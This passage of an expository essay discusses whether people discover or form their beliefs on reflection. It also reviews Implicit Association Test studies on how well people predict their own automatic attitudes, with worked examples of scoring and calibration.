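Lucy may not notice the change. Byrne discusses a man who believes life began in 4004 BC and then accepts evolution. Byrne argues that if the man has no evidence he ever held the first belief, he will change his mind without realizing it, because his memory doesn't have to keep a record of his old beliefs. So a friend who remembers Lucy's wedding plans may know better than she does that her doubt is new.

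Details that a person couldn't have worked out on the spot are also good evidence of an old belief. At the barrier, Ben can see that the bridge is closed, but not that it will stay closed for a month. If he knows about the month, and nobody has just told him, he must have remembered it from the email. Lucy's doubt can't be checked this way, because she could have just formed it from things she had always known about Schroeder.

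### Whether there was a definite belief to find

So far, we have assumed that Lucy either had a belief before the question or didn't. Crane and Farkas (2022) argue in *The Limits of the Doxastic* that this is often a mistake. They accept that some knowledge is already there to retrieve. If you know German and someone asks for the word for "hope", *Hoffnung* comes to mind. They contrast this with Sally, who wonders whether she really believes it is wrong to buy dairy products. She is certain that cows can suffer, and she knows how farms treat them. She also can't accept that a cow's life matters as much as a person's, and her children like cheese. Sometimes she buys milk from a farm that claims to treat its animals well, but she never looks into the details.

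Sally might conclude that she doesn't believe animals matter enough for her to change her habits. Or she might conclude from the same facts about herself that she has strong views about the suffering of cows, and become a vegan. Crane and Farkas think there may be no fact about whether she has discovered a belief or formed one. On their view, her conscious judgment makes her tangled dispositions definite in a way they weren't before. It can also change them, because judging that something is true usually makes a person readier to act on it. They compare the unconscious mind to a swamp, where pulling a thing out may break or alter it.

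The opposite view is that Sally's belief was "there anyway", whether or not she reflected on it. John Searle, who rejected this view, said it treats unconscious beliefs like fish deep in the sea, which have the same shape there as when they surface. People who think the mind stores beliefs as representations can accept something like this picture. Crane and Farkas point out that even Schwitzgebel, who doesn't think beliefs are stored this way, thinks there is a fact about how far someone's dispositions already fit a belief. On either account, finding out what you believe is different from changing your mind.

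A defender of definite beliefs could say that Sally has several, such as that cows suffer and that people matter more, but hasn't drawn a conclusion from them. Her verdict would then be a new judgment, and discovering a belief would still differ from deciding what to believe. Crane and Farkas could answer that these beliefs are no more definite (it is unclear, for example, how much more she thinks people matter), and that some of what guides Sally may be neither clearly a belief nor clearly a taste.

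If we asked Sally the same question on several days without telling her anything new, she might give one answer while thinking about breakfast and another after passing a farm. We couldn't tell from her answers whether she had no definite belief or whether each setting had reminded her of a different part of what she believes.

The definite view seems right about Ben's email, since he can recover a detail that he couldn't have made up. Crane and Farkas's view is more plausible for Sally, and perhaps for Moran's patient. As a child, the patient may have felt a mixture of envy and hurt that was less definite than a belief that her brother had betrayed her. If she eventually says "He betrayed me" and means it, she may have recovered an old belief, or she and her analyst may have turned those feelings into a new one. Her sincerity wouldn't show that she had believed it since childhood.

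## Experiments on predicting one's own automatic attitudes

When Juliet asks herself whether her Black students are less bright than the others, she sincerely answers no and learns nothing about her bias. A psychologist could instead ask her to predict her score on a test of her automatic reactions to Black and white faces. If she predicts it correctly, she must know something about those reactions, or at least about things correlated with them.

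### How the test works

The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, is a sorting task. Words and faces appear on a screen one at a time, and Juliet presses a key to sort each one to the left or the right. In a shortened version, she would do this:

1. She sorts 20 words, with pleasant ones on the left and unpleasant ones on the right.
2. She sorts 20 faces, with white faces on the left and Black faces on the right.
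3. She sorts a mixture of 40 words and faces. The left key is for pleasant words and white faces, and the right key is for unpleasant words and Black faces.
4. She sorts 40 faces with the sides swapped.
5. She sorts another mixture of 40. The left key is now for pleasant words and Black faces, and the right key is for unpleasant words and white faces.

Sorting is easier when two things that a person associates share a key. Suppose Juliet takes 700 milliseconds on average in step 3 and 820 in step 5. Her score, *D*, is the difference divided by the standard deviation of her response times, which measures how much they vary. If that is 250 milliseconds, then:

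D = (820 − 700) / 250 = 0.48

Without the division, people whose times vary a lot would tend to get large scores for that reason alone. By convention, a score between −0.15 and 0.15 means little or no preference, and a score of 0.48 means a moderate preference for white faces.

IAT scores correlate only weakly with what people say about themselves, typically between 0.2 and 0.3. Many researchers concluded from this that people were unaware of the attitudes behind their scores. The test's origins encouraged this conclusion. Gawronski (2019) explains that the test was inspired by research on implicit memory, in which past experiences affect people who don't remember them.

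But there are other reasons Juliet could get a high score and deny being biased. She might notice her reaction and either reject it or keep quiet about it. The test might also be inaccurate. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) argues that psychologists took modest correlations as evidence of a separate, implicit attitude, when the correlations could have been modest because of measurement error. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* cites research suggesting that the race IAT and questionnaires measure the same underlying attitude.

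A standard formula shows how much random error lowers a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no error. The reliability of a shortened race IAT within one session is about 0.72. If a questionnaire's reliability were 0.9 (a made-up figure), a true correlation of 1 would be measured as about 0.8. So inconsistency within a session can't by itself explain a correlation as low as 0.25. Other errors could lower the measured correlation further, for example if scores change from day to day or partly reflect how easily people switch between sorting rules.

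### Predicting five scores

Adam Hahn and colleagues (2014) tested awareness more directly in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes*. They explained to participants that a spontaneous reaction can differ from a considered opinion, then asked them to predict their scores on five IATs before taking them. Three of the tests compared Black, Asian or Latino people with white people, one compared celebrities with ordinary people, and one compared children with adults. Participants made each prediction on a scale from "a lot more positive" toward one group to "a lot more positive" toward the other.

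For each person, the researchers correlated the five predictions with the five scores. The median correlation was about 0.65, so most people had a fairly good idea of which reactions would be stronger. With only five scores, someone guessing at random would get a correlation above 0.5 about one time in five. But across many people, the correlations from random guesses would average out to about zero, and these correlations didn't.

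*Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 replications from Canada, the United States and Germany. The average relationship between predicted and measured attitudes was *b* = 0.44, which can be read as the average correlation within a person. It was 0.47 in laboratories but 0.27 online. In such studies, the average tends to be lower than the median because a minority of people predict very badly. Hahn ran or closely supervised all 17 studies, so they aren't independent confirmation.

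Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi (2023) looked for limits to this ability in a paper also called *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes*. They found that people could predict their reactions to a wide range of things, including many that would be hard to guess. People predicted their own reactions much better than observers who knew only facts such as the person's age and race. But accuracy varied widely, and the predictions matched people's explicit attitudes more closely than their implicit ones.

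The ability doesn't seem to depend on one kind of test either. Andreychik, Conlon and colleagues (2023) report in *Further Evidence That People Are Aware of Their Implicit Attitudes* that people accurately predicted their results on two other popular implicit measures.

These results count against the theory that implicit measures reveal a separate, unconscious system of attitudes. They don't show whether people detect their reactions or infer them, because people could predict accurately either way.

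### Knowing the pattern but not the size

Suppose Mara and Tom take five tests that compare nurses with other professions. A higher score means a stronger preference for nurses. They predict their scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where anything up to 33 means "slightly more positive toward nurses".

| Nurses compared with | Mara's score | Tom's score | Mara's prediction | Tom's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
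| Teachers | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| Farmers | 0.2 | 0.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Actors | 0.3 | 0.6 | 15 | 15 |
| Lawyers | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20 | 20 |
| Bankers | 0.5 | 1.0 | 25 | 25 |

Mara's predictions rise exactly in step with her scores, so her correlation is 1, and so is Tom's. But Tom's preference is twice as strong as Mara's on every test, and their predictions don't reflect this. If we compare them on bankers alone, they make identical predictions, so we can't tell from the predictions who has the higher score.

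In *Awareness and Calibration*, Goedderz and Hahn (2024) use *awareness* to mean knowing the pattern of your own reactions, and *calibration* to mean describing their strength as other people would. To be well calibrated, Tom has to know what others mean by a "slight" preference and be willing to use a harsher word for his own. He could fail at either and still be fully aware of which groups he reacts to most strongly.

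Some researchers had correlated predictions with scores across people, found little relationship, and concluded that people were unaware of their attitudes. Hahn's participants were also poorly calibrated when compared with one another. They were convinced that all their biases were mild, and milder than other people's.

Goedderz and Hahn expected people to be better calibrated about a subject that isn't embarrassing, so they asked 105 German students to predict their results on IATs comparing plain bread with bread rolls, croissants, crispbread, cake and sweet pastry. They compared these students with 359 people who had taken IATs about social groups in the same laboratory. Reactions to baked goods and to social groups were equally strong on average (*D* = 0.42, ignoring direction). But the students used the whole scale when predicting their reactions to baked goods, while the social-group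 participants mostly avoided anything stronger than "slightly more positive". The students also predicted some preference on 91% of their tests, compared with only 71% for the social-group participants.

As expected, predictions across people were more accurate for baked goods (*b* = 0.39) than for social groups (0.21). The results fit the idea that people avoid harsh labels for their social biases, but they don't show whether participants were being polite or really thought their biases were slight.

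### Knowing yourself or knowing your culture

A person could also predict their scores well without knowing anything about themselves. Most people know which groups their society looks down on, and could correctly infer from this that they have picked up some of the same reactions.

To check for this, researchers can see how well one participant's predictions match someone else's scores. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, had 86 people predict five tests of gender stereotypes, such as how strongly they associated men with mathematics and women with language. They then paired each participant with another at random, and repeated this 1,000 times. Goedderz and Hahn did the same with their two groups. The results are averages:

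| | Gender stereotypes | Social groups | Baked goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own predictions | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Another participant's predictions | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Own predictions, allowing for the other person's | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| The other person's predictions, allowing for one's own | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The study with the most accurate predictions gives rather weak evidence of self-knowledge. On the gender tests, a random stranger's predictions were almost as good as the person's own. The researchers designed the tests so that stereotypical reactions produced high scores on three and low scores on the other two. Anyone who knew the stereotypes could therefore get most of the pattern right. When the researchers allowed for the direction of each stereotype, people's predictions were still related to their scores, but much less strongly (*b* = 0.21).

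The baked-goods study gives better evidence, although its predictions were the least accurate. Tastes in bread vary more, so a stranger's predictions were much less useful and added almost nothing to the participant's own. The participants must have been using information specific to themselves.

Participants could have based their predictions on their own behavior, such as buying a croissant every morning, as Bem's theory would suggest. But they had also rated how much they liked each food. These ratings alone predicted their test scores (*b* = 0.30), but not after the researchers controlled for the predictions (0.01). The predictions remained just as strongly related to the scores after the researchers controlled for the ratings. This suggests that people had noticed a reaction that their ratings didn't fully express. However, some of the predictions' advantage may have come from the prediction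 question being more like the test, since it showed the same pictures side by side and the rating question didn't.

What people notice when they predict a stereotype is less obvious. You can't tell from a warm feeling toward women whether you associate them more with language or mathematics. Rahmani Azad and colleagues suggest that people may notice how easily something comes to mind, such as a male mathematician compared with a female one. Carruthers can accept this, because his mindreading mechanism receives feelings and mental images. Nichols and Stich would have more trouble explaining the predictions if the stereotype is only an association, since their mechanism needs a sentence to copy.

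### Attitudes made in the laboratory

Participants had been familiar with bread and social groups long before the experiments. Kurdi, David Melnikoff and Morris removed this advantage in *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, which reports eight experiments with 6,794 people. They introduced participants to new targets and tried to push their explicit and implicit evaluations in opposite directions. They wanted to know whether someone who had come to like a target, but scored as if they disliked it, would predict a score showing liking or dislike.

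Participants usually predicted liking. Averaged across the experiments, explicit evaluations shifted by 0.59 standardized units in one direction, and implicit evaluations shifted by 0.22 in the other. Predictions shifted by 0.37 in the same direction as the explicit evaluations, so on average people were wrong about the direction in which their automatic reactions had changed, not just the size of the change.

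Individuals' predictions were still somewhat related to their scores (β = 0.30), but this came almost entirely from people whose conscious and automatic evaluations agreed. β was 0.35 for them and only 0.06 where the evaluations conflicted. Participants seem to have relied on what they consciously thought of the target, which gave the right answer only when their automatic reaction matched it.

The results were similar across two ways of creating the attitudes and two implicit measures, the IAT and evaluative priming. In an evaluative priming task, a picture appears just before a word, and the person says whether the word is good or bad. People usually respond faster when the word matches their reaction to the picture.

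A mechanism that simply detected people's automatic attitudes should have worked for new ones too, so the experiments favor inference. They fit Carruthers's account particularly well, because he expects people to misreport their attitudes when the cues are misleading. A defender of detection could say that the mechanism copies only beliefs, not automatic associations. That would explain the failures, but then detection couldn't explain why people predicted their other reactions so well.

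In an earlier conference paper, *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, the researchers reported four studies with 4,448 people and concluded that implicit attitudes are largely unconscious. The newest version of their eight-experiment paper, *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation*, presents that conclusion as one of several possible interpretations.

### How much the wrong predictions prove

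Calibration doesn't explain the wrong predictions. Someone who avoids harsh labels might call a strong dislike "slight", but that is different from predicting a liking. The results also don't depend on comparisons between people, because they held when the researchers compared each person's reactions to different targets.

The IAT's unreliability is a bigger problem, but only for some results. Suppose a participant likes a target both consciously and automatically, but gets a negative score because of a few slow responses. If the researchers sorted people by their measured scores, this person would count as having conflicting evaluations, and an accurate prediction would look like a mistake. Such cases could make the difference between 0.35 and 0.06 too large. But random errors should mostly cancel out across thousands of people, so they can't easily explain why the average prediction moved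 the wrong way.

A stronger reply is that the explicit evaluation masked the implicit one. The explicit evaluation had shifted more than twice as much, and participants had just been thinking about the information behind it, so they may have had a faint negative feeling and ignored it. The experiments would then show only that people don't always use what they can sense. But this reply wouldn't help Juliet much, because her considered opinion of her students also conflicts with her automatic reaction and could mask it in the same way.

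The new attitudes may also have been too recent to produce a noticeable feeling. A child who grows up around a prejudice has that reaction thousands of times and could learn to recognize it. Andreychik and Bayha (2025), in *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, provide some evidence that repetition matters. They flashed something unfamiliar to 204 participants, too briefly to be seen consciously, either 30 times or not at all. Only the group with 30 exposures accurately predicted their implicit evaluations.

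These people didn't know they had seen the thing, so they couldn't have inferred their reaction from having seen it. They may have noticed a feeling of familiarity or liking when it appeared again. This is close to the test Morris proposed using the mere exposure effect, though nobody trained the participants to notice anything.

But the study doesn't fully answer Kurdi and his colleagues. People in the other group may have had hardly any reaction to predict. Repeated exposure also tends to increase conscious liking, so participants could have based their predictions on that. To show that people can sense a new automatic attitude directly, an experimenter would have to combine repeated exposure with information that gave people the opposite conscious opinion.

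The baked-goods study also shows that people don't always predict their scores by repeating their explicit attitudes, since their predictions contained information that their liking ratings didn't. Perhaps people use their gut reactions when these are strong and familiar, and their explicit attitudes otherwise. Both methods could feel the same to them.

### Ways of being aware of an attitude

Some of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "awareness." The philosopher Jules Holroyd distinguishes three ways a person might become aware of a bias. Juliet could *infer* that she is biased after reading that most people with her background are. She could *observe* it in her behavior, perhaps by noticing that she rarely calls on her Black students. Or she could learn about it by *introspection*, if she notices that she feels surprised when one of them says something clever.

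People do sometimes observe their biases. In a study by Monteith and colleagues, more than half the participants noticed while taking an IAT that they weren't responding as they thought they should. But Hahn's participants made their predictions before taking the tests, so they can't have based them on watching themselves respond.

Berger, in *Implicit Attitudes and Awareness*, points out that participants could have predicted their scores from their earlier behavior. A patient with yellow skin can work out that something is wrong with their liver before a doctor confirms it. In the same way, Juliet could predict a high score because she remembers treating Black students unfairly.

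Rosenthal's theory of consciousness requires awareness that doesn't seem to come from inference or observation, which Berger calls *subjectively unmediated* awareness. Awareness is *subjectively mediated* when you know what you based it on, as when Moran's patient accepts her analyst's interpretation. On Berger's view, an attitude is implicit only if you are unaware of it or aware of it only in a mediated way.

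The distinction concerns how your awareness seems to you, not how your brain produces it. Berger can therefore agree with Carruthers that people always interpret themselves, often too quickly for them to notice.

Berger's main argument is that if people like Juliet knew about their biases as they know their own addresses, they would be insincere when they denied them or acted surprised by their scores. Mahzarin Banaji, one of the psychologists behind the IAT, has described her shock when she first took the test. She found it so hard to associate Black faces with good words that she at first thought the test was faulty.

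Gödderz (2023), in *Tell Me Your Biases*, explains the surprise differently. In her experiments, feedback about racial bias surprised people until they had paid attention to their biased reactions. She concludes that these reactions are often preconscious, much like the first strokes of the clock in Dehaene's example. Juliet could therefore be sincerely surprised by something she could have noticed all along. This fits Morris's idea that people miss their own mental events because they aren't attending to them.

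Berger could say that attention reveals only a gut feeling, from which people then infer their attitude. In a study by Ranganath and colleagues, participants reported more negative "gut reactions" than "actual feelings" toward gay people, and the gut reactions correlated well with their implicit attitudes. Berger thinks such a feeling may be a conscious emotion that only accompanies the implicit attitude, as yellow skin accompanies liver disease.

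This reply works only if the feeling isn't part of the attitude. On Gendler's account, a feeling is one of the three parts of an alief, so someone who notices the feeling is already aware of part of the alief. If the IAT mainly measures such feelings, people may be directly aware of much of what it measures, even if they have to infer anything further about what they believe.

Berger suggests asking people how they made their predictions, which Hahn's team didn't do. People's awareness is probably mediated if they mention their past behavior, and may be unmediated if they can't say how they knew. But people sometimes make up plausible reasons for their answers, as participants in the choice blindness studies did. Someone who had consulted a gut feeling might still cite her past behavior because it sounded like a better reason.

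### Knowing the attitude but not what it does

Gawronski and Corneille (2024), in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects*, reviewed the evidence that people are unaware of their attitudes, of what caused them, or of how they affect behavior. Juliet might know that Black students tend to surprise her when they make good comments, but not know that she picked up this reaction from films. Or she might know both and still not realize that the reaction lowers the grades she gives. They found that strong evidence of unawareness was "surprisingly scarce" for all three.

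This doesn't mean people are usually aware of their automatic attitudes. Many of the studies may not have been able to determine whether participants were aware of theirs. For example, in an experiment by Uhlmann and Cohen that Berger describes, male participants tended to prefer a male candidate for a job and to adjust which qualifications they considered important to fit him. Those who thought they were being more objective showed more bias. They may not have known about their attitude toward women, or they may have known about it but thought they had kept it out of their decision.

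Berger takes such cases as evidence that people aren't directly aware of their implicit attitudes. But Berger concedes that we often don't know how our ordinary beliefs affect us either. To show that the participants were unaware of the attitude itself, the experimenters would have had to ask about it separately, perhaps by asking them to predict their IAT scores before choosing a candidate.

### Whether making predictions changes people

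Hahn and Gawronski (2019), in *Facing One's Implicit Biases*, found that people who predicted their IAT scores became more likely to acknowledge that they were biased, and that their explicit evaluations moved closer to those scores. People who only took the tests showed no detectable change in either.

The prediction task seems to have mattered because it made people attend to reactions they would normally have ignored or rejected. Knowing that the researchers would soon measure their reactions does not seem to have made people more honest, since those who only took the tests knew this too, and it made no noticeable difference.

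Rahmani Azad and colleagues found a similar change with gender stereotypes. After participants predicted their IAT scores and took the tests, their ratings of how strongly they associated each trait with men or women moved somewhat toward their actual scores (*b* = 0.20, controlling for earlier ratings), although nobody had told them those scores. The study had no group that took the tests without making predictions, so it is weaker evidence that predicting caused the change.

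These findings fit Morris's hypothesis, because a change in attention seems to have been enough for people to report something new. They also fit Carruthers's account, in which attending to a feeling gives a person more to interpret. They are harder to explain if people can never become aware of their automatic attitudes.

But some people who acknowledge a bias after predicting it may not have discovered anything. The instructions may have made a bias easier to admit by telling participants that their spontaneous reactions could differ from their considered opinions. Some participants may already have known about their bias. Others may have inferred, while looking at the faces, that someone like them was probably biased. Participants in Kurdi's experiments also paid attention to how they would react, yet many predicted the opposite of what happened, whether or not they were confident. So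 if Juliet predicts that she will score as biased and then says, "I suppose I am," we would need to compare her prediction with her score, and with what a stranger would have guessed, before concluding that she had noticed her own reaction.
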